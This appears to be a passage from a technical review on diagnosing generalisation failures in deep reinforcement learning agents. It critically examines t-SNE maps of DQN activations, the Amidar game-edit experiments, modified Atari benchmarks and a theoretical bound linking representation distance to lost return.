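t-SNE doesn't fully preserve even the distances to neighbours. If we add 100 to every squared distance in the example, each exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The nearest two states are now at 10.05 and 10.20 instead of 1 and 2, so the second is only 1.5% further away than the first rather than twice as far. The probabilities t-SNE uses for them are still 0.82 and 0.18.

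### The first maps of deep Q-networks

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) let a trained deep Q-network play Space Invaders for two hours of game time. They ran t-SNE on the activations of the last hidden layer and coloured each point by the value the network predicted for that state. Screens full of enemies and nearly cleared screens both had high values. They attributed this to the network having learned that clearing one screen brings another full of enemies to shoot. Some neighbouring states looked quite different, partly because of the orange bunkers, which matter little near the end of a level. Mnih and colleagues took this as a sign that the network learns representations that support adaptive behaviour.

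The colours are weaker evidence than they look, because states with nearby representations necessarily have similar predicted values. The screenshots are more informative, because different-looking screens need not have similar activations, but the figure includes only a small selection.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) turned such maps into a method for analysing agents. They trained a deep Q-network on each of three Atari games and recorded 120,000 states from its play. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 principal components and applied a fast approximation of t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30 according to an earlier version of the paper. They coloured the points by predicted value, by time, and by features programmed for each game, such as the position of the ball or the oxygen left in a submarine. Clicking on a point brought up its game frame and a saliency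 map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the predicted value. A three-dimensional version had arrows from each state to the next.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets above the wall. On the map, the states in which the agent dug the tunnel formed three clusters, separated by the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues therefore interpreted the three clusters as an "option", the field's term for a sub-task with its own policy and conditions for starting and stopping.

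The Seaquest map revealed a weakness in how the agent handled divers. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers, with a large bonus for bringing up six at once. The agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts, and never collected more than two divers. States with a diver on board formed their own clusters, but their predicted values were no higher than those of other states. The saliency maps suggested that the agent sometimes mistook a diver for an enemy. Colouring the map by predicted value and by hand-made features exposed the weakness, without any use of distance on the map.

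In Pacman, the clusters matched the number of bricks left in the maze, and the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order. States with a rare bonus box, worth 100 points, also had their own cluster, with a low predicted value. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the low value to reward clipping, which limits every reward during training to between −1 and 1.

"Graying the Black Box: Understanding DQNs" concludes in general that the network groups states hierarchically and learns a specific policy for each region, and that this explains the success of deep reinforcement learning. The maps support the claim about what the network learns better than the claim that this explains its success. Every map came from an agent that had learned its game to some degree, so the maps can't show whether an agent that learned nothing would have had fewer clusters. The games also have phases, which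 any network that responds to what is on the screen might separate.

Reading the maps by eye took a lot of work, and Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated it for Breakout and Pacman in *Visualizing Dynamics*. Their algorithm divided the map into 20 clusters, assigning each state partly by the positions of the states just before and after it. They then counted how often the agent moved from each cluster to each of the others. This gave them a 20-state model of the game, from which one can compute each cluster's value and best next cluster. In most clusters, episodes in which the agent moved to the best next cluster more often also earned more reward. This check is an advance on colouring the map by predicted value because it uses actual reward. Their other check, that the model's values agree with the network's, is partly circular because the clustering algorithm received the network's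 value estimates as input. The clusters also inherit any distortion in the t-SNE coordinates.

### Clusters without t-SNE

*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, by Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), makes three criticisms of this earlier work. Atari scenes are fixed, so states may cluster because their pixels are similar and not because they mean the same thing for play. Features designed by hand for one game don't transfer to another. And t-SNE gives unstable maps with no automatic way to find clusters.

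They therefore moved to Procgen, where levels with the same rules look different. They trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy network directly. Alongside the agent, they trained a small network to turn each representation into two coordinates, using an objective similar to t-SNE's. A second component has eight learned cluster centres and assigns each state to the closest. After training, the map is a fixed function, so any new state has a definite position on it.

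With nearly 25,000 states from the game CoinRun, halving the number of states or changing the random seed drastically rearranged the t-SNE map but left the learned map unchanged. The learned map is a fixed function, so it was bound to stay the same, and a stable map can still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence, which counters the pixel criticism. They measured how far the pictures in each cluster were from the cluster's average picture, before and after training. This distance rose from 77 to 100 in the game FruitBot and from 88 to 142 in Ninja, though only from 105 to 110 in Jumper, so the trained networks were grouping pictures that looked less alike.

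Fifteen people also watched clips sorted by cluster and rated how consistently each cluster showed the same skill, on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages for the three games were between 4.1 and 4.3. The raters didn't score clips sorted in any other way, so it isn't clear how much lower the scores would have been for, say, clusters based on pixels.

The larger problem is that the method alters what it measures. The agent's policy receives the cluster number as an input, and the paper reports that joint training makes clusters denser in the full representation as well as on the map. A t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent had no clear clusters, while one of the modified agent had many. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that clustering is inherent in deep reinforcement learning. The modified agents scored about as well as ordinary ones, but a researcher diagnosing an existing agent can't retrain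 it with an extra module and assume its representation is unchanged.

### From a gap on the map to a failing agent

On a map, test states may form a cluster away from the training states. This separation implies that the agent will fail in the test states only if the activations are far apart in activation space itself, the difference changes what the agent does, and that change lowers its reward.

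Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map may not reflect distances in the original data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tried the method on artificial data with known structure. They made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced the spacing fairly well, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the spacing. Cluster sizes were also unreliable. Two clusters looked about the same size on the map, although one was ten times as spread out as the other. At a perplexity of 2, even 500 random points from a single Gaussian formed pronounced clumps.

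Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data with well-separated clusters, there are other data with almost no separation that produce exactly the same t-SNE maps. They construct these data by adding a constant to all squared distances, which cancels out as described above, until all points are almost equally far apart. They demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The constructed data keep the order of the distances, so the map still correctly shows which points are closest to each other, but even careful inspection of the gaps between clusters can't reliably show how separated the clusters are in the original data.

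The near-duplicate frames that distort nearest-neighbour scores also affect these maps, so a new episode could form an island even under training conditions. Before attributing an island to a changed wall or background, a researcher should check whether new episodes without the change also form islands.

t-SNE can also make unfamiliar states look familiar, which is more dangerous for a diagnostic than the reverse error. t-SNE first gives each state a set of neighbour probabilities that add up to 1, however far away its nearest neighbour is. An isolated state therefore keeps at least half the average state's total similarity to the others, and this pulls it towards them on the map. Bergam and colleagues proved that on a large map, the gap around a single outlier can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of everything else, however remote the outlier really is. In practice, the gap was seldom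 more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found the same with a neural network's activations. They trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and then gave it pictures of textures. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars. In the original activations, these pictures resembled both the training images and the other textures, so the map made their membership in those clusters look far more certain than it was.

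In the 2015 deep Q-network paper, Mnih and colleagues drew a second Space Invaders map that combined the agent's states with states from a human player. The two sets overlapped, and they inferred that the representations generalise to states from policies other than the agent's own. The overlap is weak evidence for this because, although we would expect it if the network treats the human's states as familiar, t-SNE can also produce it when the states are unfamiliar. Comparing nearest-neighbour distances in the 512 activations would have been more convincing, but it would still not have shown that the agent could play well from those states.

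t-SNE produces coordinates only for the states it was run on. To place a new state, one can either rerun it with that state included or freeze the old points and find the best position for the new one. Liu and colleagues studied the second option by moving an input in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping clusters. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. A state that lies between two familiar situations would therefore look like an ordinary member of one of them.

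Rerunning the method usually changes the map little. Liu and colleagues found that removing one point from a set of 1,000 to 5,000 shifted the whole map by about 3–7%. But Bergam and colleagues made two clusters disappear from the map by adding one point. Their data had 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and they placed the new point at the overall mean. In that many dimensions, the mean was closer to most of the points than the other members of their cluster were.

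PCA maps avoid these problems, but they drop some components. A state that differs from the training states only in those components, like point B in the earlier two-unit example, will appear among them on the map. A representation as small as the three numbers in the accelerator study can be plotted in full.

Even if a gap on a map reflects a real separation in activation space, the agent may perform well or badly in the isolated states. Zahavy and colleagues' maps include several isolated groups. The first states of each episode lay apart from the rest, and the agent predicted their values wrongly. The final states also had a region of their own, which Zahavy and colleagues count as a success. One Breakout cluster contained states in which a bug lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel, and the agent gave these high values, as it did the other tunnel states. Isolation didn't imply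 unfamiliarity either, because none of these groups was new to the agent, which had, for example, started every training episode in an initial state.

An agent can also fail in the middle of a familiar cluster. In Ninja, the agent has to touch a mushroom at the far right of the level, and Zhang and colleagues found a cluster of states from the final approach. In one episode, the right-hand wall was visible but the mushroom wasn't. The agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time, and all these states fell in the final-approach cluster. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the wall rather than the mushroom. If so, this is conflation, and a search for isolated points would have missed it.

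The early maps do not establish a link between a gap and failure, but their evidence about the score display comes closest. In Seaquest, the map position jumped a long way when the score went from three digits to four. In Breakout, clearing the first screen of bricks earns 448 points and brings up a second screen that differs only in the score. The best agents of the time scored about 450 of a possible 896. Saliency maps confirmed that the score pixels influence the predicted values. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that agents were overfitting to the score and suggested training one without those pixels. However, the jump and the poor result came from different games, and an agent that rarely clears the first screen would have had little practice on the second whether or not it was overfitting.

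### Using a map to plan an experiment

Maps can suggest explanations, which a researcher can then test by changing the state. Zhang and colleagues did this in Jumper, where the agent searches a cave for a carrot using a radar. The cluster for reaching a carrot below the agent included states with no carrot in view, so they suspected that the radar alone determined the cluster. They deleted the carrot from a state in that cluster, and the state stayed in the same cluster. This is the right kind of test, but a limited one. With only eight clusters, the activations could have moved far without crossing a boundary, and they did not report whether the agent's score changed.

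A fuller procedure would be:

1. Compute each test state's distance from the reference set in the full activation space, before drawing any map. Set the threshold on held-out episodes.
2. Draw a PCA map with components from the reference set alone, and t-SNE maps with several perplexities and seeds. Colour the points by the distances from step 1, so that unfamiliar states stand out even if t-SNE has put them among the training states. Colour them by episode as well, and disregard gaps that appear on only some of the maps.
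3. Look at the frames in each region and write down a hypothesis that names one element of the game.
4. Change only that element and let the agent play on from both versions of the state. Record the distance, the chosen action and the return for each. Simulators such as the Amidar version built by Witty and colleagues allow edits of this kind.
5. Repeat with a change to an element that shouldn't matter, to find out how much any edit disturbs the activations.

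In Breakout, the score hypothesis predicts that the agent should play worse on the first screen if the display shows a score of 500 throughout, and better on the second screen if it shows a low score. If the false score moves the activations a long way but the return stays the same, the network is sensitive to the digits, but they do not cause the agent's failure on the second screen.

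## The Amidar experiment, which changed one game element at a time

In 2018, Witty and colleagues changed one element of the game Amidar at a time, let a trained agent play on, and recorded both its reward and its activations. The claim that representation distance predicts failure comes from their preprint, although its evidence for the failures is much stronger than its evidence about distance.

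### The game, the simulator and the agent

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment. Five enemies walk along the same lines, and touching one ends the episode.

Nothing in the game is random. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent can score well by memorising one good route. Littman, who co-wrote the study, concludes in his lecture slides on it, *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, that the agent had learned a path instead of principles.

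Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, so they could edit it. A user can choose which of the 88 line segments are already filled, add new segments, move or delete enemies, and put the player anywhere. The simulator draws the altered game correctly, so the agent receives a normal picture of a legal position. An adversarial attack, by contrast, leaves the game as it is and changes the pixels in whatever way does the most damage. The team picked its edits at random and kept them small.

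The agent was a deep Q-network with three refinements that were standard at the time:

- A dueling network splits into two streams after the convolutional layers. One estimates the value of the state, V(s), and the other the advantage of each action, A(s, a). The Q-value is V(s) + A(s, a) minus the average advantage.
- Double Q-learning changes the number that the network learns to predict. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, that number is r + γQ_old(s′, a*). The current network chooses a* as the best action in s′, and an older copy of the network supplies its value. If one network did both jobs, it would tend to pick actions that it overrated by chance and then learn from the inflated values.
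- Prioritised replay stores past moves and trains most often on those that the network predicted worst.

The agent received the usual four greyscale frames and chose among five movement actions. During training, any increase in score counted as a reward of 1. The agent's reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

### Four off-policy tests and five edits

Four of the tests used off-policy states, which the trained agent can reach but normally doesn't. In each, the agent took control partway through a game, after 100, 200 or up to 900 steps.

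- Human starts: four people played 30 games each. The team selected 75 long recordings and took nine states from each.
- Agent swaps: a differently trained agent played the opening.
- Random actions: the agent played the opening itself and then made 10 random moves in one test and 20 in another.

The other five tests used unreachable states, which the team produced by editing the board before play began.

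- Added segment: one new vertical line at a random location.
- Filled segments: one to four segments that the player would normally have to cover were already filled.
- Enemy removal: one to four enemies were missing.
- Enemy shift: one enemy started 1 to 20 steps further along its path.
- Random start: the player began on a random free tile, at least one tile away from any enemy.

A state from a human game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once, including the player's position, the filled segments and the timing of the enemies, so it is hard to know why the agent fails there. When only one element is edited, a failure must come from that change or something that followed from it.

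### Reward and value error

Witty and colleagues count an agent as generalising well only if it passes two tests. Its return has to be close to the best possible return, and its prediction of its own return has to be accurate. They therefore report two measures. Total accumulated reward is the return without discounting. Value estimate error is

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

where v̂(s) is the return the network predicts and v_π(s) is the return the agent goes on to collect. If the network predicts 12 and the agent gets 2, the error is 10.

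Neither reward nor value error is enough on its own. A low reward isn't always the agent's fault, as noted earlier, and an agent can play terribly with a small value error. For example, if it walks straight into an enemy and correctly predicts the low reward that results, its value error is zero.

To find out how much reward each edited game offered, the team also trained a separate benchmark agent on each of the five edits.

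### What the edits did to the reward

In the preprint's opening example, filling a single segment before the game started cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. The average results are nearly as bad. *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, 2020), a thesis proposal by another of the preprint's authors, lists the averages for every agent and test. The table combines the results for the fully trained agent with the preprint's benchmark figures. Rewards are percentages of what the fully trained agent earns in the ordinary game, and value errors are fractions of the reward earned in the same test.

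| Test | Agent's reward | Size of value error | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random actions | 100% | 0.01 | – |
| 20 random actions | 94% | 0.03 | – |
| Agent swaps | 15% | 0.31 | – |
| Human starts | 9% | 0.67 | – |
| Added segment | 62% | 0.01 | 94% |
| Enemy removal | 38% | 0.08 | 14% |
| Enemy shift | 35% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Filled segments | 10% | 0.49 | 77% |
| Random start | 6% | 1.43 | 90% |

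With filled segments or a random start, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without completing a single segment. The reward lost by filling segments can't explain this, since the team filled at most four of the 88.

The benchmark agents rule out another explanation, that the edited games are too hard or that this kind of network can't learn them. An agent trained on random starts earned 90% of the normal reward, fifteen times as much as the agent that had never seen them. The ratio was almost eight for filled segments, about two for the enemy shift, and about one and a half for the added segment.

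Enemy removal is the exception. The benchmark agent earned only 14%, less than the 38% earned by an agent that had never trained with enemies missing. A good player could do better than 14%, so the benchmark agent must have learned badly, and its result doesn't show how much reward was available. Its value error was still close to zero because it accurately predicted its own low reward, which illustrates why the team wanted two measures.

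The off-policy tests have no benchmark agents. Part of the loss after human starts may come from the starting positions themselves, for instance if a person had already filled much of the board or steered the player into a corner.

Twenty random moves put the player out of step with all five enemies but reduced the reward by only 6%. Putting just one enemy out of step by 20 moves or fewer reduced it by 65%. A plausible reason is that the agent made random moves throughout training to explore, so it had practised recovering from them, whereas the enemies had always followed the same schedule.

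If that is right, whether a state is reachable matters less than whether the agent has practised in similar states. The results after human starts and agent swaps fit this, since those states were reachable but the agent did almost as badly in them as in the worst edited games.

### Overestimated values

The network's value estimates were about right in the ordinary game, with small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were consistently too high. (Lee prints these errors with a minus sign but describes them as overestimates, which should be positive under the definition above.) Double Q-learning reduces overestimation of the values that the agent trains on, but this reduction evidently did not extend to states outside the agent's experience.

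Witty and colleagues describe reward and value error as "very highly anti-correlated". In the table, their rank correlation over the nine tests is about −0.97. This is partly because each error is divided by the reward in the same test, so a small reward makes the quotient large. If we multiply the two columns to undo the division, the errors range from under 1% of the normal reward (added segment) to about 9% (random start). The rank correlation is then about −0.88, which is still strong for nine tests but does not measure the relationship within single states.

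Value error can't warn of a failure in advance, because computing it requires the return that the agent goes on to collect. Representation distance can be computed as soon as the agent sees a state, so it would be more useful if it predicted generalisation failure.

### How strong the distance result is

Witty and colleagues extracted the activations of the network's last layer and computed how far the test states lay from the training data. They plotted the distances as five smooth curves, one for each edit. They reported that the agent did not "recognize" the states from random starts and filled segments, the two most damaging edits. In their list of findings, they call distance "strongly anti-correlated" with generalisation.

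"Strongly" is hard to justify from this evidence. The paper gives no correlation coefficient. Each curve may contain thousands of states, but a correlation with average reward would rest on only five data points. With so few, even a coefficient of −0.87 would fall just short of the usual 5% significance level. The paper says only that the worst edits produced the unfamiliar states. If distance had nothing to do with reward, the two worst of the five edits would still have the two largest distances one time in ten.

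They also don't say exactly what they measured. They don't name the metric, and Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance can put the same states in opposite orders, as in the two-unit example. They don't specify which training states they used or whether they took the nearest one or an average. "The last layer" is also ambiguous, because a dueling network has two final hidden layers side by side. If it means the output layer, the distances compare one set of five Q-values with another, and a large distance means only that the network predicted unusual returns, which is close to what the value-error result already showed.

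The curves leave out the off-policy tests, which would have tested the hypothesis better. Human starts and agent swaps ruined the agent's play, while random actions hardly affected it. If distance predicts failure, the states from the first two should be far from the training data and the random-action states should be close to it. The results also aren't broken down by the size of each edit. The team filled between one and four segments and shifted an enemy by 1 to 20 steps, so they could have checked whether larger edits led to both larger distances and lower rewards. Without that check, the result supports only the weaker claim about whole conditions.

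A more serious problem is that the failure may have partly caused the distance. After a random start the agent tended to stand still. A competent agent rarely stands still for long, so the training data would contain few states in which the player is at its starting point while the enemies are well into their rounds. If the measured states came from the whole episode, every step of standing still would add an unfamiliar state to the curve. The distance would then be large because the agent was stuck, whatever the cause. Measuring only the first state of each episode, before the agent has acted, would settle this. The preprint refers to "test points" but does not specify when in the episode they occur.

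A fair comparison would also match states by time. Lee drew a t-SNE map of the last-layer activations from a single run and found that when a state occurred seemed to matter more for its position than which edit had produced it. Episodes with filled segments or random starts ended early, so their states come from a different part of the game than those of longer episodes.

The t-SNE map is also weak evidence against the main claim. States with filled segments, missing enemies and an added segment stayed close together on it, although the agent earned 10%, 38% and 62% of its normal reward in those games, respectively. The evidence is weak because t-SNE can pull remote states towards the rest. Still, if filled-segment states were as unfamiliar as the density curves suggest, one might have expected the map to show some sign of it.

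### Did the network overlook the enemies?

Witty and colleagues also mention conflation as a possible cause of failure. The large distances make this unlikely for filled segments and random starts, but it is a real possibility for the enemy shift. Littman's slides include a saliency map of the agent and list the player and the score, but not the enemies, as the parts of the screen that most affected the network's outputs. A network that barely responded to the enemies would produce nearly the same representation before and after the shift, and the agent would follow its usual route into an enemy that was not normally there.

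The enemy-removal test counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the agent ignores enemies. In Intervenidar, removing some enemies doesn't change how the others move. An agent that ignored enemies would therefore have walked its normal route and earned its normal reward, with fewer enemies to run into. The trained agent lost 62% of its reward, so the missing enemies must have changed what it did. The network apparently responds to enemies, but not in a way that helps it avoid them when they are somewhere new. Comparing the distance for each single shifted enemy with whether the agent then collided with that enemy would show how much of the loss is due to conflation.

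### Agents that generalised better

The team also trained agents in different ways, hoping that some would cope better with the edits. These are Lee's figures for several of them, again as percentages of what the fully trained baseline agent earns in the ordinary game:

| Agent | Ordinary game | Added segment | Enemy removal | Enemy shift | Filled segments | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
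| Baseline, 50 million actions | 100 | 62 | 38 | 35 | 10 | 6 |
| Baseline, stopped at 20 million | 57 | 38 | 34 | 34 | 19 | 11 |
| Half the units in the fully connected layers | 103 | 60 | 50 | 47 | 12 | 8 |
| Half the convolutional filters | 96 | 48 | 26 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| One convolutional layer fewer | 87 | 64 | 59 | 48 | 18 | 9 |
| 50 random actions at the start of each training episode | 106 | 77 | 66 | 62 | 19 | 12 |

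Longer training had mixed effects. Between 20 and 50 million actions, the agent's reward rose from 57% to 100% in the ordinary game but fell from 19% to 10% with filled segments. The longer training clearly helped when the game had an added segment. Witty and colleagues conclude that training until the reward stops rising can reduce generalisation. That is true of the two edits that hurt the agent most, but not of all five.

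The results for smaller networks are also mixed. Halving the number of filters made the agent worse at most of the edits, but removing a convolutional layer made it better at all of them. According to the preprint, shrinking the fully connected layers gave the largest improvement. In Lee's figures, however, the agent with one fewer convolutional layer does better on every edit than the agent with smaller fully connected layers, though it scores lower in the ordinary game.

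Random actions at the start of training episodes helped most. Witty and colleagues describe the gain as almost twofold for human starts and all five edits. That is about right for four of the edits, but Lee's figures show a gain of only about a quarter for the added segment and a little under half for human starts. With a shifted enemy, the agent earned 62%, close to the benchmark agent's 74%, but it earned only 19% with filled segments and 12% after a random start. Fifty random moves give an agent practice at being in unusual places, but not at playing on a board where the wrong segments are filled.

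These agents would have allowed a second test of the distance claim. If unfamiliar representations cause the failures, the agent with random starting actions should place the shifted-enemy states closer to its training states than the baseline agent does, relative to the normal spread in each network. The change should be smaller for filled segments. In the preprint, Witty and colleagues report distances for only one agent and do not say whether they were smaller in the agents that did better. More varied training states would probably reduce nearest-neighbour distances anyway, because there would be more states to be near, so a researcher would also need to check that distances fell most where reward improved most.

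To examine the learned representations in another way, the team froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected layers for 25 million steps in a version of the game where enemies choose their path from the track around them. If the frozen layers had extracted generally useful features, the agents that generalised best should have learned the new game best, but they did not do so consistently. This is a reason not to treat "a good representation" as one property, but it has little bearing on distance in the last hidden layer, because the retraining replaced that layer.

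### What became of the claim

The short workshop version of the study, *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Witty, Lee and colleagues, reports the same brittleness and value errors but not the distance result. The journal version appeared in *Applied AI Letters* in November 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. Witty and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract limiting their analysis to deep Q-networks. Neither the preprint's abstract nor the journal's mentions distance.

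In his summary slide, Littman nonetheless states the claim more strongly, calling prediction error and distance in the internal representation "good predictors of poor generalization". The same slides describe a follow-up by Zhang and Littman that compared a deep Q-network with PPO in CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels. Large prediction errors were again associated with failure. Errors were smaller on training levels than on test levels, and the difference disappeared when the agents trained on enough levels. These results support only the claim about prediction error, since the slides contain no distances for CoinRun.

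### Modified Atari games since then

The brittleness itself has held up well. In their 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on two new versions of Amidar, one that draws the player as a paint roller and one that draws the enemies as pigs. The rules stay the same. The scores are averages over the middle half of the episodes:

| Agent | Original Amidar | Player as paint roller | Enemies as pigs |
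|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| M-DQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |

M-DQN and i-DQN are newer variants of the deep Q-network, but PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly, so the problem is not confined to the Q-networks that Witty and colleagues studied. It also occurs when the game isn't fully predictable. While these agents trained, the game ignored the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeated the previous one, so an agent couldn't get through by memorising a sequence of moves.

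PPO and i-DQN fail on different changes. PPO lost three quarters of its score when the player was drawn as a paint roller, but did slightly better than usual against pigs. i-DQN lost nearly 90% of its score against pigs and about a fifth with the paint roller, and the smaller drop is within the range of chance. This would make an unusually clear test of representation distance, because each edit changes the same pixels for both agents. If distance predicts failure, the paint roller should produce the larger distance in PPO's network, and the pigs should produce the larger distance in i-DQN's. A measure that only reflects how much the picture has changed would rank the two edits the same way for both agents.

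In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the player's protective shields sideways, first by one pixel and then by three. The DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 and then to 475. PPO's score hardly changed at one pixel and fell by less than a fifth at three. These graded edits could be used to test whether the distances between the DQN's representations rose as steeply as its score fell, and whether they stayed small in PPO.

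Nobody appears to have made these measurements. Blüml and colleagues compare scores before and after each edit. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) may come closest to repeating the 2018 analysis. It compares differences in what several agents attend to in Breakout with how much reward they lose when the bricks or the score display change colour. However, attention patterns describe which objects influence an agent, not distances between activations.

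The most recent work makes such experiments easier to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in code that runs on graphics processors, much as Witty and colleagues had rebuilt Amidar. Earlier modifications overwrote the game's memory, so they could change only what was stored there. In the rebuilt games, researchers can also move the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games lost reward on most modifications, including ones that made the game easier. Researchers using the benchmark are expected to report the score in the original game, the score in the modified game and the change between them, so they don't have to report activations here either.

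Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change a game's difficulty or the best way to play it, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. Witty and colleagues dealt with this by training a benchmark agent for every edit, at a time when 50 million actions took considerable computation. In the rebuilt games, 100 million steps of training from pixels take less than an hour on one processor. A researcher could now train a benchmark agent for each of dozens of edits and have far more than five points to plot against distance.

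## What theory says about representation distance and lost reward

Plots of distance against reward can show a correlation, but not how one leads to the other. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues derived a mathematical link. They consider an agent trained for continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated walker. It trained on clean images and now sees the same environment with a visual distraction f, such as a new background. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much return the agent can lose, based on how far the distraction moves its representations. Under strong assumptions, the loss is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small, but the theorem gives no guarantee when the distance is large.

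### From a shifted representation to a lower return

The derivation relies on Lipschitz continuity. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

With L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot crosses a line has no finite L, because positions on opposite sides of the line can be as close together as we like.

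Lyu and colleagues assume that six constants exist:

| Constant | Limits the change in | per unit of change in |
|---|---|---|
| L_r1 | the reward | the state |
| L_r2 | the reward | the action |
| L_π1 | the action | the representation |
| L_φ | the representation | the state |
| L_t1 | the next state | the current state |
| L_t2 | the next state | the action |

Two runs of the same agent can also differ by luck. To remove luck from the comparison, the proof draws all the random numbers ξ₀, …, ξ_T before the episode starts. The number ξ₀ determines the starting state, and each later state follows from a fixed rule F:

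s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t, ξ_t)

Reparameterisation fixes all the randomness in advance. If wind pushes a drone around, this means writing down every gust before take-off. Two flights with the same list of gusts can then differ only if the drone starts in a different place, acts differently or obeys different physics. Reparameterisation also keeps the source of randomness the same while the policy changes during training, so results from supervised learning can be applied.

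The rest takes four steps:

1. Let ϱ be a limit on how far the distraction moves any representation, so that ‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖ ≤ ϱ for every state s.
2. The action then changes by at most L_π1 · ϱ.
3. The reward at that step changes by at most L_r2 · L_π1 · ϱ.
4. An episode has T + 1 steps. Adding up their discounted rewards multiplies the change by 1 + γ + … + γ^T, which equals (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ).

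The result is the part of the bound that depends on the distraction:

representation term = L_r2 · L_π1 · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ)

Suppose L_r2 = 1, L_π1 = 2, γ = 0.99 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The last factor is then almost exactly 100. If the distraction moves representations by at most 0.1, the return changes by at most 1 × 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 20. If it moves them by up to 0.5, the limit is 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can collect more than 100 anyway, so that limit is uninformative.

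### Changed starts and changed physics

The theorem also allows the test environment to differ slightly in other ways. Let ε be the largest difference between the training and test starting states for the same random number, and ζ the largest difference between the next states that the old and new physics produce. Two more terms join the bound:

start term = λ · ε · (1 + γν + … + (γν)^T)

dynamics term = λ · ζ · (the sum over t = 0, …, T of γ^t · (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1))

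Here λ = L_r1 + L_r2 · L_π1 · L_φ limits how much reward can change per unit of difference between two states, both directly and through the agent's different action. The factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step is at most ν = L_t1 + L_t2 · L_π1 · L_φ. If ν is 1.2, a starting difference of 0.01 can exceed 1 after 26 steps. Unless γν is below 1, both terms grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

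The three-term bound holds for any fixed policy. Another version compares the test return with the average return over the n episodes the agent trained on, and adds terms for the limited sample. One of these is proportional to √(m/n), where m is the number of parameters in the policy. For a million parameters and 500 episodes, √(m/n) is about 45, before multiplying by any other constants. Bounds this large can't predict an actual score, though they might still show which quantities matter. If the test rewards also differ from the training rewards by at most some amount per step, the bound grows by the discounted sum of that amount.

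### Why a large distance need not be costly

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap "can only be small if" the representation distance is small. This doesn't follow from an upper bound, because a loss that is at most 100 could still be 0.

An agent controlling a cart on a track is a simple counterexample. The agent's representation has two numbers, an estimate of the cart's position and the brightness of the background, and the policy uses only the position. A new background raises the brightness by 100 without changing the position estimate. The representation moves by 100, but the policy chooses the same actions, so the agent loses no reward.

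Lyu and colleagues justify this by saying that ϱ is the only factor in the bound that a designer can control. Even if true, that would be a reason to reduce ϱ, not evidence that the gap must be large when ϱ is large. It also conflicts with their suggestion later in the paper that policies can be made more robust by controlling L_π1. In the cart example, a policy that ignores brightness is robust in this way.

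The theorem does support an inference from large losses to large distances. If the starts and physics are unchanged, and the constants are those from the worked example, a loss of more than 20 would require at least one representation to move by more than 0.1. A researcher who knew these constants could therefore rule out a large loss if every distance was small. Inferring a large loss from large distances would require a lower bound on the loss, which the paper doesn't give.

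The product L_π1 · ϱ limits the loss of reward, and it stays the same when activations are rescaled. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured changes in actions as well as in representations when they compared six training methods.

### The drift that the proof leaves out

Step 3 compares two actions in the same state. The proof repeats this comparison at every time step along one fixed sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and calculates how the rewards would differ if the agent chose its actions from distracted pictures of those states. In real play, a different action can lead to a different next state, so by the tenth step the distracted agent may be in a completely different state.

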